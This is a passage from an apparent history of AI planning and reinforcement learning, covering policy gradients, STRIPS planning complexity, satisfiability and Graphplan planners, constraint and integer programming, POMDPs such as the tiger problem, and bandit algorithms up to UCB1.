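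The engineers put more weight on guarantees. One of the book's results is that if policy iteration estimates the value of each policy with an error of at most ε, the policies eventually come within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best possible value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this bound is 180, which is useless for the worn machine of the first section, whose best value is only 77.1. The bound covers the worst case, and practical results were often much better, but the policies could keep cycling instead of settling on one.

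Bertsekas also borrowed an idea from backgammon for his "rollout algorithms", which start from an existing rule of thumb for a problem such as scheduling. They try each possible next decision, simulate following the rule for all later decisions, and choose the next decision with the best average result. This is one step of policy iteration, and a single step often produces most of the improvement.

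### Improving the policy directly

Another weakness of learning values is that when the estimates for two actions are nearly equal, a tiny correction can reverse the choice and change the policy abruptly. Pollack and Blair's hill-climber avoided this by changing the policy itself in small steps, but it had to find each improvement by random trial. Ronald Williams of Northeastern University had shown in 1992, with a family of methods he called REINFORCE, how to estimate the direction of improvement from experience.

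Suppose a program makes a single decision and takes action a with probability π(a), which depends on adjustable weights θ. Action a earns r(a), so the average reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a). Its gradient, which shows how J changes with each weight, is

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a)

because the gradient of ln π is the gradient of π divided by π. In the last expression, each action's term is multiplied by the probability of taking it, so the sum is an average over the actions the program takes. The program can therefore act, observe the reward r, and change its weights by

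Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ln π(a)

The number b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. It doesn't affect the average change, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of ∇ln π(a) is zero. But it can greatly reduce the noise.

The worn machine shows how much difference a baseline makes. Suppose the owner repairs it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. Repairing it now is worth 64.4, and running it once more before repairing it is worth 62.0. The gradient of ln π is 1 − p for repair and −p for running. Without a baseline, and leaving out α, θ changes by 64.4 × 0.5 = 32.2 if the owner repairs the machine and by 62.0 × (−0.5) = −31.0 if the owner runs it. The average change is 0.6, which favours repair, but the owner would need thousands of tries to detect it because single changes exceed 30 in each direction. With a baseline of 63.2, θ changes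 by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 after a repair and by (−1.2) × (−0.5) = 0.6 after running it, so every try correctly moves θ towards repair.

The method extends to sequences of decisions. The probability of a sequence is the product of the policy's probabilities and the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they disappear from the gradient, and the program doesn't need them. Each action's ∇ln π is multiplied by the total reward that followed it. That total also depends on everything else that happened afterwards, so REINFORCE usually learns slowly.

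Learned values can reduce this noise. In a paper for a conference in late 1999, Sutton, David McAllester, Satinder Singh and Yishay Mansour proved what is now called the policy gradient theorem. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The value of a state is V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), and by the product rule its gradient is

∇V(s) = Σ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s) + Σ π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a)

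Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The reward and the transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, so ∇Q(s,a) is γ times the expected gradient of the next state's value. Replacing that gradient in the same way, again and again, leaves one term for each state along the way:

∇J = Σ d(s) Σ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

The outer sum runs over states and the inner sum over actions, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. Changing the policy also changes which states the program visits. This effect would be hard to calculate without a model, but the formula needs no separate term for it.

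The theorem helps explain the pole-balancing program of 1983. If the program's critic predicts correctly, the error δ averages Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the value of the action minus a baseline. Changing the policy in proportion to δ ∇ln π(a|s) therefore follows the gradient on average. The program's actor used a rule close to this.

Sutton and his co-authors also showed when an approximate Q can replace the true one without changing the gradient. The approximation has to be linear, its features have to be the components of ∇ln π, and its weights have to be the best fit for the current policy. They proved that, under these conditions and with suitable step sizes, alternating between fitting Q and changing the policy converges to a policy that no small change can improve. Such a policy may still be far from the best one, and the proof requires a fresh fit of Q after every change of policy, which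 takes a great deal of experience. Vijay Konda and Tsitsiklis presented a similar result for actor-critic methods at the same conference.

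## Constraint solving, operations research and faster planners, 1987 to 2001

Most AI planning research in the 1980s did not use probability. Researchers assumed that the program knew the starting situation completely and that every action had one certain result. But planning researchers also moved toward mathematics in the 1990s, when they began to turn planning problems into standard mathematical problems and borrow general methods for solving them.

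### STRIPS

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built the STRIPS planner for a robot in 1971, and its notation outlived it. A state is the set of facts that are true at the moment. An action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. For example:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | lorry at depot, parcel at depot | parcel in lorry | parcel at depot |
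| Drive | lorry at depot | lorry at shop | lorry at depot |

At first the lorry and the parcel are both at the depot. The goal is to have the parcel in the lorry and the lorry at the shop. Loading and then driving achieves this. Driving first gets the lorry to the shop but makes it impossible to load the parcel, because it deletes the fact that the lorry is at the depot, which loading requires, and no action restores it.

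A STRIPS problem is a Markov decision process in which every transition probability is 0 or 1, as Boutilier, Dean and Hanks point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. STRIPS notation is compact, but a planner that lists every state faces Bellman's curse of dimensionality, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### How hard planning is

In 1987 David Chapman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a planner called TWEAK with a proof that it would find a plan whenever one existed. He also proved that problems in its notation could imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every such problem whether a plan exists.

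Chapman's proof needed an unlimited supply of facts. Bylander (1991), in *Complexity Results for Planning*, allowed only a fixed, finite set and proved that deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. Planning is in PSPACE because a program can guess a plan one action at a time and remember only the current state. It is also as hard as any problem in the class, because facts can represent the contents of a computer's memory and actions can imitate its steps.

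Plans can also be extremely long. Suppose n facts represent the digits of a binary number, and each action turns one digit from 0 to 1 and all the digits to its right from 1 to 0, provided those are all 1. The only way to get from 000…0 to 111…1 is to count through every number in between, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions, or more than a billion when n is 30.

STRIPS planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, it is still NP-hard. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact complexity of that case as an open question.

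These results ended hopes of a planner that would be fast on every problem, but they did not show how hard practical problems are.

### Plans as logical formulas

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman of AT&T avoided the worst case by limiting the length of the plan. The PSPACE result depends on plans that may be exponentially long (Kautz and Selman 1996). When plans are limited to moderate length, planning is NP-complete, and so is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A program can therefore translate a planning problem into a formula and give it to a general satisfiability solver.

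For a two-step plan in the lorry example, each fact needs a variable for its truth at the start, after step 1 and after step 2, and each action needs one for each step. This makes 16 variables. Solvers usually take a formula as a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its terms is. Some of the clauses are:

- **Start:** the lorry is at the depot at time 0.
- **Goal:** the parcel is in the lorry at time 2.
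- **Precondition:** not Load in step 1, or the lorry is at the depot at time 0.
- **Effect:** not Drive in step 1, or the lorry is not at the depot at time 1.
- **No change without a cause:** the parcel is in the lorry at time 0, or it is not in the lorry at time 1, or Load in step 1.
- **Conflict:** not Load in step 1, or not Drive in step 1.

The full translation has 38 clauses. A systematic solver guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences. Suppose it guesses that Drive happens in step 1. The conflict clause then rules out loading in step 1, and the lorry's absence rules out loading in step 2, so the parcel never gets into the lorry and the guess must be wrong. Drive must therefore happen in step 2 for the lorry to reach the shop. That leaves only step 1 for loading, so the solver has the whole plan after one wrong guess.

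If nobody knows how long the plan should be, the program tries several lengths. When the shortest plan has seven steps, the program might try 2, 4, 8, 6 and 7, in that order.

Selman, Hector Levesque and David Mitchell had introduced a different kind of solver, GSAT, in 1992. GSAT gives every variable a random value, then repeatedly flips the variable whose change leaves the fewest clauses false. After a fixed number of flips, it starts again from new random values. On difficult random formulas with 140 variables, GSAT took about 14 seconds and a systematic solver took 4.7 hours.

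Its successor, Walksat, picks a false clause at random and flips one of its variables, which makes that clause true but may make others false. If Walksat can flip a variable in the clause without making any other clause false, it does. Otherwise, it chooses the variable that would make the fewest other clauses false half the time and a random one the other half, which helps it escape from assignments that no single flip improves. Neither program can prove that a formula has no solution.

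### Where the hard formulas are

A fair test of such solvers needs hard formulas, but random formulas had often proved easy. In 1992, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque explained why by generating random formulas in which every clause had three different variables, each negated with probability ½, and varying the number of clauses per variable.

A random assignment makes such a clause true with probability 7/8. A formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. With 50 variables and 100 clauses, the average is almost two billion, so a solver easily finds one. With 400 clauses, the chance that any solution exists is less than one in 100 million, and a systematic solver soon runs into contradictions.

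Researchers called the abrupt change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. It happens near 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half the formulas have a solution. The systematic solver needed by far the most steps there, because it could search for a long time before finding that a guess was wrong. The transition can't be located from the average number of solutions. With 50 variables and 215 clauses, or 4.3 per variable, the average is still about 380 even though about half the formulas have none, because a few have a great many.

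Peter Cheeseman, who had defended probability in the 1980s, had found similar peaks in 1991 with Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor, in problems such as colouring the points of a graph so that linked points have different colours. Researchers had previously known only that some cases of an NP-complete problem were probably hard. Now they could identify which random cases were hard, and they tested new solvers on those.

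The number 4.3 does not apply to formulas that describe real tasks. One of Kautz and Selman's delivery problems has 1,141 variables and 10,719 clauses, or over nine clauses per variable, according to the benchmark files on Hackage, a software archive. The formula still has a solution, which Walksat found in about two seconds.

A formula's difficulty could also depend on luck. Carla Gomes, Selman and Kautz showed in 1998 that a systematic solver could get stuck for hours after a few bad early guesses. Adding some randomness to the guesses and restarting the solver whenever it had backtracked too often could cut the average time from hours to seconds.

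### Graphplan

Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst of Carnegie Mellon University found another way to prepare a problem before searching. Their program Graphplan, described in *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (1997), builds a graph with alternating layers of facts and actions. The first layer holds the facts that are true at the start, the second holds every action they allow, and the third holds every fact that could then be true. Because the graph lists facts instead of whole states, it grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

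Graphplan also marks pairs of actions or facts that cannot occur together. In the lorry example, Load and Drive both appear in the first action layer, but they exclude each other because Drive deletes a precondition of Load. At this stage, "parcel in lorry" can come only from Load and "lorry at shop" only from Drive, so these facts also exclude each other. Graphplan can therefore reject a one-step plan without search. One layer later, the parcel can already be in the lorry when Drive takes place, so the conflict disappears. Graphplan then works backwards from the goals to find the plan.

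Blum and Furst compared Graphplan with two leading planners, Prodigy and UCPOP. One test was to change a flat tyre and put the tools away, which takes 19 actions. Graphplan needed just over a second, while the other two found no plan in ten minutes with the goals in their usual order. Graphplan was written in a faster programming language but ran on a slower computer.

Kautz and Selman then ran Graphplan against satisfiability solvers. They translated Graphplan's own graph into clauses automatically, and also wrote more compact clauses by hand. The times are in seconds, and the last two columns are for Walksat:

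| Problem | Actions in plan | Graphplan | Clauses from the graph | Clauses written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 34 | 520 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Deliveries | 65 | not solved | 240 | 1.9 |
| Blocks, medium | 18 | 27,115 | too large | 22 |
| Blocks, large | 36 | not solved | too large | 937 |

The largest gains thus came partly from human work on the clauses. The automatic translation was still about a hundred times faster than Graphplan on the rocket problem, but the problems that involved rearranging stacks of blocks became too large for it. Graphplan did better than either solver on an artificial problem designed to test the ordering of actions.

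The two kinds of solver also complemented each other. On the large blocks problem, Walksat was the only solver that found the 36-action plan, but proving that 34 actions were not enough required a systematic solver.

### Heuristics from an easier problem

Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner went back to heuristic search, which is guided by an estimate of the distance to the goal. Programmers had usually devised this estimate by hand for each problem. Bonet and Geffner's planner, HSP, computed it from the STRIPS description by ignoring everything the actions delete.

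In this relaxed problem, a fact stays true once it becomes true. At the start of the lorry example, the goals are two actions away. After Load, they are one action away. After Drive, loading is impossible because no action can make "lorry at depot" true again, so the estimate is infinite and the planner chooses Load.

Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, so HSP approximates its length. A fact that is already true costs 0. For any other fact,

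cost(fact) = 1 + min over actions that add it of Σ cost(precondition)

and the estimate for a state is the total cost of the goals. This is a Bellman equation over facts instead of states. If every action has just one precondition, HSP's calculation is a standard algorithm for shortest paths.

HSP can count the same action twice because it adds up the actions needed for each goal separately. Suppose a person wants to hang two pictures and must first fetch a hammer. Each picture takes two actions, so HSP estimates four, although three are enough. Hoffmann and Nebel use an example of this form in *The FF Planning System* to explain the method of their planner, FF, which runs Graphplan on the relaxed problem. Since no action in the relaxed problem deletes anything, no two actions exclude each other, and Graphplan finds a relaxed plan without backtracking. FF uses the number of actions in that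 plan as its estimate, which is three in this example.

FF then looks for a state with a lower estimate, first among the states one action away, then two actions away, and so on. It moves to the first one it finds and never goes back. It considers only "helpful" actions, those that achieve something the relaxed plan needs at its first step. In one scheduling problem with 50 objects, this left 7,663 of 523,030 possible successor states to consider. If FF reaches a dead end, it starts again with a slower, more thorough search.

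Hoffmann and Nebel also explained how a planner could do so well even though planning is PSPACE-complete. In nearly all the test problems researchers used, a program could in principle find a plan quickly, though not necessarily the shortest one. Hoffmann and Nebel admitted designing FF with many of these problems in mind.

### The planning competitions

The first international planning competition took place in Pittsburgh in June 1998. Of the five planners that took part, only HSP made no use of Graphplan's ideas. Four entered the STRIPS track. The table combines the results published by the planning conference ICAPS in *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998* with the number of problems in each round:

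| Planner | Solved, round 1 (of 140) | Average time, round 1 | Solved, round 2 (of 15) | Average time, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbox (satisfiability and Graphplan) | 63 | 1.5 s | 8 | 2.5 s |
| HSP (heuristic search) | 82 | 35.5 s | 9 | 25.9 s |
| IPP (Graphplan) | 63 | 7.4 s | 11 | 17.4 s |
| STAN (Graphplan) | 64 | 55.4 s | 7 | 1.3 s |

The averages cover different sets of solved problems, so they are not a direct comparison of speed. In the first round, 52 problems went unsolved, and the organisers did not name a winner.

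Most of HSP's lead came from a task that people would find trivial, in which a robot with two grippers has to carry balls from one room to another. The other planners guaranteed or aimed for short plans, and spent too long searching through the many equivalent ways to pair up the balls. HSP had the robot carry one ball at a time. Its plans could be very wasteful. At first, only HSP solved one delivery problem, with a plan of 112 actions, but STAN later found a plan with 37.

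ICAPS lists 15 teams for the second competition, in 2000. Bacchus (2001), in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition*, reported that the new planners were orders of magnitude faster than those of 1998. FF did best among the fully automatic planners. It solved one 50-block problem in 1.27 seconds, while System-R took 892. However, FF solved only about two-thirds of the larger blocks problems, while System-R solved them all.

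Kautz and Selman predicted in 1999 that satisfiability solvers would improve so quickly that separate research on planning methods would become superfluous. FF's success a year later counted against this, as did the results of a separate competition track for planners that received advice from people about each type of problem. The winner of that track, TALplanner (Doherty and Kvarnström, 2000), used hand-written rules in temporal logic to cut off unpromising plans.

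### Simon's call and two kinds of solver

For decades, operations researchers had been simplifying problems to get estimates. Herbert Simon, who had founded AI with Newell and others, thought AI and operations research should never have drifted apart. In 1958 he and Newell had presented heuristic problem solving in the journal *Operations Research* as the profession's next advance. In *Two Heads Are Better than One* (1987), Simon called on the two fields to collaborate. Operations research had exact methods for problems that fit a numerical model, and AI had heuristic search and ways of representing knowledge for problems that did not.

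AI and operations research came into closest contact through two methods for the same kind of problem. Operations researchers used integer programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables, some of which must be whole numbers, subject to linear constraints. AI researchers had developed constraint programming, which gives each variable a list of possible values and repeatedly removes those that cannot be part of any solution.

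Integer programming works well for finding the best total. Suppose a lorry can carry 10 tonnes, and three crates weigh 6, 5 and 5 tonnes and are worth 9, 7 and 7. The solver first allows fractions of crates, so the best load is the heaviest crate and four-fifths of another, worth 14.6. No load of whole crates can be worth more than this, and their values are whole numbers, so the two lighter crates, worth 14, are the best choice. When the bound is not this tight, the solver splits the problem into cases, such as loads with a certain crate and loads without it, and computes a new bound for each. A basic constraint program has no such bound and may have to try far more combinations to prove that it has found the best one.

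Constraint programming works well when the hard part of a problem is fitting the choices together. Suppose one machine must do job A, which takes 4 hours and has to finish by hour 7, and job B, which takes 5 hours and has to finish by hour 10. If B went first, A could not finish before hour 9, so A must go first. B then cannot start before hour 4. B must also start by hour 5 to finish on time, so A must start by hour 1. The program has now ruled out most of the possible starting times without trying any of them.

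An integer program can express the same choice with a variable y that is 1 if A goes first and 0 if B does:

start of B ≥ start of A + 4 − 10(1 − y)

start of A ≥ start of B + 5 − 10y

When the solver allows fractions, it can set y to ½. The constraints then become "start of B ≥ start of A − 1" and "start of A ≥ start of B", so the simplified problem lets both jobs start at hour 0, even though the machine can do only one job at a time.

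Barbara Smith, Sally Brailsford and colleagues reported an extreme case in 1996. At a yachting rally, some boats were to host parties while the crews of the others visited them over six half-hour periods. No crew could visit the same host twice, no two visiting crews could meet more than once, and no host boat could exceed its capacity. Every attempt with integer programming failed because the models became enormous. Constraint programming solved the problem quickly, though it needed a little help from the researchers.

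### Hybrids

Since the methods had complementary strengths, researchers combined them. In 2001 Vipul Jain and Ignacio Grossmann of Carnegie Mellon studied how a factory could assign orders to machines at the lowest cost and meet every deadline. An integer program chose the cheapest assignment, and a constraint program checked whether each machine could complete its orders in time. If a machine could not, the integer program received a new constraint that ruled out that combination of orders, and the process repeated. Jain and Grossmann reported that this could be hundreds of times faster than either method alone.

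Companies and conferences also brought the fields together. In 1997 ILOG, a French company that sold constraint programming software, bought the maker of CPLEX, a leading integer programming solver. A series of meetings on combining constraint programming, AI and operations research began in 1999.

Constraint programmers borrowed specialised algorithms from operations research. In 1994 Jean-Charles Régin used matching theory, which deals with pairing items from two sets, to enforce the rule that a group of variables must all have different values. If three meetings need separate hours and only two hours are free, comparing the meetings two at a time does not reveal the conflict, but Régin's method detects it. Scheduling programs adopted similar methods for deciding which job must come first on a machine.

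Influenced by AI, operations researchers became more interested in heuristics and in languages that let people state a problem without first turning it into linear constraints. Fred Glover presented tabu search in a 1986 paper about the links between integer programming and AI. Tabu search is a local search that temporarily forbids reversing recent changes, to avoid returning to solutions it has already tried.

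Operations research and AI still disagreed about who should simplify a problem. Boutilier and colleagues observe that an operations researcher often builds a compact model by hand, leaving out whatever seems irrelevant. AI researchers wanted programs that could start from a description written by someone without an operations researcher's training and find the simplifications themselves. They kept this aim when they took up Markov decision processes for planning under uncertainty.

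## Planning and exploration under uncertainty, 1993 to 2006

The fast STRIPS planners of the 1990s assumed that every action succeeds. If each of a robot's moves succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-move plan goes as written only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The robot therefore also needs instructions for what to do when a move fails.

### From plans to policies

AI researchers first tried to extend their existing planners. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) review several attempts in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A planner called CNLP had no information about how likely each outcome of an action was, so it wrote a branch for every possible outcome. Another, BURIDAN, used probabilities to search for a plan that was likely enough to reach the goal, but the plan could not depend on anything the robot saw along the way.

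Planning toward a goal state was also a problem when the work had no end. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that brings coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Its work is never finished, because new mail and requests keep arriving. If people often want coffee, the robot should wait in the coffee room when it has nothing else to do, but a planner that stops at a goal state has no basis for sending it there.

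A Markov decision process (MDP) covers both cases. Its policy gives an action for every state, including the states the robot reaches by accident, and its rewards can represent how much late coffee matters relative to an untidy laboratory. A growing number of AI planning researchers adopted the model from about 1993. Boutilier and colleagues, who surveyed this work in 1999, wrote that others held back because nobody had explained MDPs in terms familiar to planning researchers, and because many doubted that the algorithms could handle problems of a realistic size. The standard algorithms from operations research needed a list of all the states.

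### Describing a large problem briefly

Suppose a workshop has ten machines in a line, each either Good or Worn. A worn machine passes on rough parts, which wear out the next machine faster. If nobody repairs anything, the first machine stays Good with probability 0.8, and the others follow this table:

| This machine now | The machine before it | Chance that this machine is Good next period |
|---|---|---|
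| Good | Good | 0.8 |
| Good | Worn | 0.6 |
| Worn | Good or Worn | 0 |

A full table of transition probabilities for a single action has a row and a column for each of the workshop's 1,024 states, or 1,048,576 entries. The factored description, which treats each machine separately, needs at most 38 numbers, with two for the first machine and up to four for each of the others. Each entry in the full table is a product of these numbers. If only the first machine is Worn, the chance that the workshop will be in the same state next period is 0.6 × 0.8⁸, or about 10%.

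With thirty machines, the full table has more than 10¹⁸ entries, while the factored description, a Bayesian network covering two successive periods, has 118. In general, if each of n true-or-false variables depends on at most k others, the network has at most n2ᵏ entries instead of 2²ⁿ. The office robot has 400 states, so the full table for one of its actions has 160,000 entries, while the network for moving to the next room has 66.

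Researchers also added probabilities to STRIPS notation by listing the possible sets of changes an action can make and the chance of each. This is convenient when the changes occur together but works badly when they are independent. If a robot sprays ten parts and each has a 90% chance of being painted properly, a network needs ten numbers, while a list of outcomes needs 1,024 entries.

A problem with a short description may not have a short solution. If the machines did not affect each other and each had its own mechanic, the workshop would split into ten separate problems with two states each. But a single mechanic who can repair only one machine at a time has to consider the condition of all ten before choosing which one to repair.

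### Abstraction and decomposition

Operations researchers had also grouped similar states to reduce computation, but their methods still had to go through every state at least once. AI researchers wanted methods in which the amount of computation depended on the number of variables rather than the number of states.

One method adapted an old planning technique called goal regression, which works backwards from the goal to find the conditions under which an action achieves it. When outcomes are uncertain, the program starts with groups of states that have the same reward, then finds the conditions under which an action leads to each group with the same probability. States that meet the same conditions have the same value, so the program calculates it only once. It stores the values in a decision tree, which tests one variable at a time and leaves out variables that don't affect the value.

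On a manufacturing problem with 1.7 million states, the tree had 40,000 leaves but only 178 different values. A program using a more compact diagram, which stores identical branches only once, solved the problem in seven minutes. A problem with 268 million states took about four hours. When every state had a different value, however, building the trees made the program about 100 times slower than the ordinary method. Boutilier and colleagues point out that nobody had yet tried these methods on a real application.

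A program can shrink the problem further by accepting an approximate answer. If coffee matters far more to the office robot's user than mail or tidiness, the program can keep only the variables that affect coffee, which reduces 400 states to 20. It can also drop states that the robot can never reach from its starting point. Graphplan's analysis, extended to handle uncertain actions, removed 9 to 16 of the 31 true-or-false variables in one problem.

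Decomposition divides a problem into parts that affect each other only through a few states, as the rooms of a building connect only through doorways. The program guesses the values of the doorway states, solves each room separately, corrects the guesses and repeats. The mathematics came from operations research, where George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe had published a method in 1960 for splitting up large linear programs. Boutilier and colleagues knew of no good general way for a program to find the parts itself, so AI researchers, like operations researchers, still depended on a person who understood the problem.

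### When the state is hidden

All these methods assume that the robot knows its state, but a robot in a long corridor may be unable to tell one junction from another. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability O(o|s',a) of observing o after action a has led to state s'.

A robot that reacts only to its latest observation must do the same thing at every junction that looks alike. It does better if it keeps a belief state b, which gives the probability of each state in view of everything it has done and seen. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

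b'(s') = O(o|s',a) Σ P(s'|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a)

The sum runs over the states s that the robot might have been in, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief state contains all the past information that is relevant to the future. A POMDP is therefore an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, though it has infinitely many states.

The control engineer Karl Åström showed this in 1965, and Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik published an exact algorithm in *Operations Research* in 1973. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman brought the model to AI planning researchers in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). They liked that it treats looking and acting alike. Earlier planners had a separate category for actions that gather information, but many actions both gather information and change the world. For example, a robot that drives into a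 dead end learns where it is from the collision.

The older work had been neglected even in its own field. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, one of the algorithms in Sondik's 1971 dissertation went unused for more than 25 years. When someone implemented it, it was faster than every other method from before 1994.

### The tiger problem

Cassandra and his co-authors illustrated the model with a small example that became standard. A person faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, and opening the other earns a reward of 10. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Once the person opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues.

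With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

so the person should listen again. A second growl from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15 once more. The probability becomes 0.970, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

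In the endless discounted game, the best policy is to listen until one side is two growls ahead and then open the other door. A third growl would raise the value of opening to 9.4. Waiting for it would be worthwhile if the game ended with the first door and had no discount, but here each extra turn of listening delays all the later prizes. If hearing is only 65% reliable, one side has to be five growls ahead.

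A program that carries out this policy only has to keep count of how far one side is ahead, without calculating any probabilities. Some POMDPs have no such simple solution, because the best policy needs unlimited memory.

### Values made of straight lines

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a table can't hold their values. Sondik found that a finite set of straight lines can represent these values if the number of remaining steps is limited.

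Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. If there is time for only one action, the three choices are worth:

- **Open the right-hand door:** 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100
- **Open the left-hand door:** 10 − 110b
- **Listen:** −1

Each is a straight line in b. The value of a belief is the height of the highest line at that point, so the value function has three straight pieces that meet at b = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Listening is best between those points.

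The same reasoning applies to longer plans. A plan for several steps specifies a first action and what to do after each possible observation. It has one expected value if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. Its value for a belief is the average of the two, weighted by b and 1 − b, which again gives a straight line. The best value is the maximum over all plans, so it is piecewise linear and curves upwards at both ends, where a person knows where the tiger is and can choose better. With more than two states, the lines become flat surfaces.

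Planning is difficult because the number of possible plans grows so quickly with their length. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 3 × 3² = 27 for two steps, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. Most are not the best choice for any belief, so only five of the 27 two-step plans are needed, and all five start by listening. The exact algorithms build longer plans only from useful shorter ones. The witness algorithm of Cassandra and his co-authors searches for a belief at which some new plan is better than all those found so far, and stops when there is none.

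In 1994 the largest problem they had solved had 23 states. In 1998 they reported that the algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

### How hard POMDPs are

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) had already explained why progress was difficult in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. When the state is visible, dynamic programming finds the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. When the state is partly hidden and the number of steps is limited, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Even with unlimited time to prepare, an agent most likely could not store the best policy in a form that would let it choose each action quickly.

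STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete too, but its input is a short list of facts that describes exponentially many states. Solving a POMDP is this hard even when the input lists every state. The best action can depend on the whole history of observations, and two possible observations per step give more than a billion histories in thirty steps.

In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves more than a given value. Boutilier and colleagues took this to mean that even finding a nearly optimal policy is undecidable when rewards are discounted, which overstates the result. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, the discount allows a program to ignore the distant future. If γ is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 1, everything after the first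 100 steps changes the total by less than 0.0003. A program can therefore approximate the best value as closely as needed by solving a long enough finite problem, although this may take far too much time. It still cannot always determine whether the best value is above or below an exact threshold.

Without a discount there is no such cut-off. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2001), showed that when the aim is the best long-run average reward and the agent observes nothing, no algorithm can even approximate the best value. They also showed that restricting the agent to policies that react only to the latest observation does not make approximation easy, because a fast algorithm that approximated the best such policy could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*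 reports that finding the best policy with a short description is easier than finding the best unrestricted one, but still at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems.

### Solving for the beliefs that matter

These results concern the worst case, and an agent normally meets only a small part of the possible beliefs. In 2003 Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun published point-based value iteration, which collects a limited set of beliefs by simulating the agent's actions. For each belief, it finds the best plan made of one action followed by plans it already has. It keeps at most one plan per belief, so there are never more plans than beliefs in the set. Each plan also gives a value for the beliefs between those in the set, as the straight lines do in the tiger problem. The error depends on the distance from the beliefs the agent can reach to the nearest ones in the set.

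Pineau and her co-authors tested the method on a game of tag with 870 states, in which a robot must find and catch an opponent it usually can't see. *Perseus* (2005), by Matthijs Spaan and Nikos Vlassis, reduced computation further by updating beliefs in random order and skipping any whose value an earlier update had improved.

In *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes* (1996), Boutilier and Poole proposed combining POMDPs with factored descriptions, but two years later Kaelbling and colleagues saw no evidence that this made planning much faster. The approximate methods had more effect. Spaan's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists applications in robot navigation, object grasping, spoken dialogue and medical treatment planning.

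### The bandit problem

Solving a POMDP requires knowing all its probabilities, but a reinforcement learner has to discover them. The convergence proofs for Q-learning assumed that the learner would keep trying every action. Since the 1930s, statisticians had studied how much to experiment, using what they came to call the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.

A gambler faces several machines, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed, unknown probability and otherwise pays nothing. Pulling the machine that has paid best so far is called exploitation, and pulling another to learn more about it is called exploration. Suppose the gambler knows that one machine pays 60% of the time. The gambler has never tried the other and considers every payoff probability equally likely, so its first pull has an expected payoff of 0.5. If it pays, the estimated probability that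 it will pay again rises to 2/3, and if not, the estimate falls to 1/3. With three pulls left or fewer, the known machine is the better choice. With four left, it is better to try the new machine first, which gives an expected total of 2.43 instead of 2.40. The first pull gives up 0.1 in expected payoff, but the gambler can keep using the new machine if it seems better.

This calculation is dynamic programming over belief states, as in a POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore pointed out in their 1996 survey of reinforcement learning that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of pulls. The statistician John Gittins had found a shortcut for discounted rewards in the 1970s. It gives each machine an index that depends only on that machine's record, and always pulling the machine with the highest index is optimal. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore concluded that such methods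 did not scale well to problems with many states.

### UCB1

Computer scientists often measured a strategy by its regret, which is the expected reward a gambler loses by not choosing the best machine from the start. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had proved in 1985 that the regret of any strategy that does well on all such problems must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls. In 2002 Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published a very simple rule, UCB1, that achieves this rate after any number of pulls. The gambler tries each machine once and then always chooses the one with the highest

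x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

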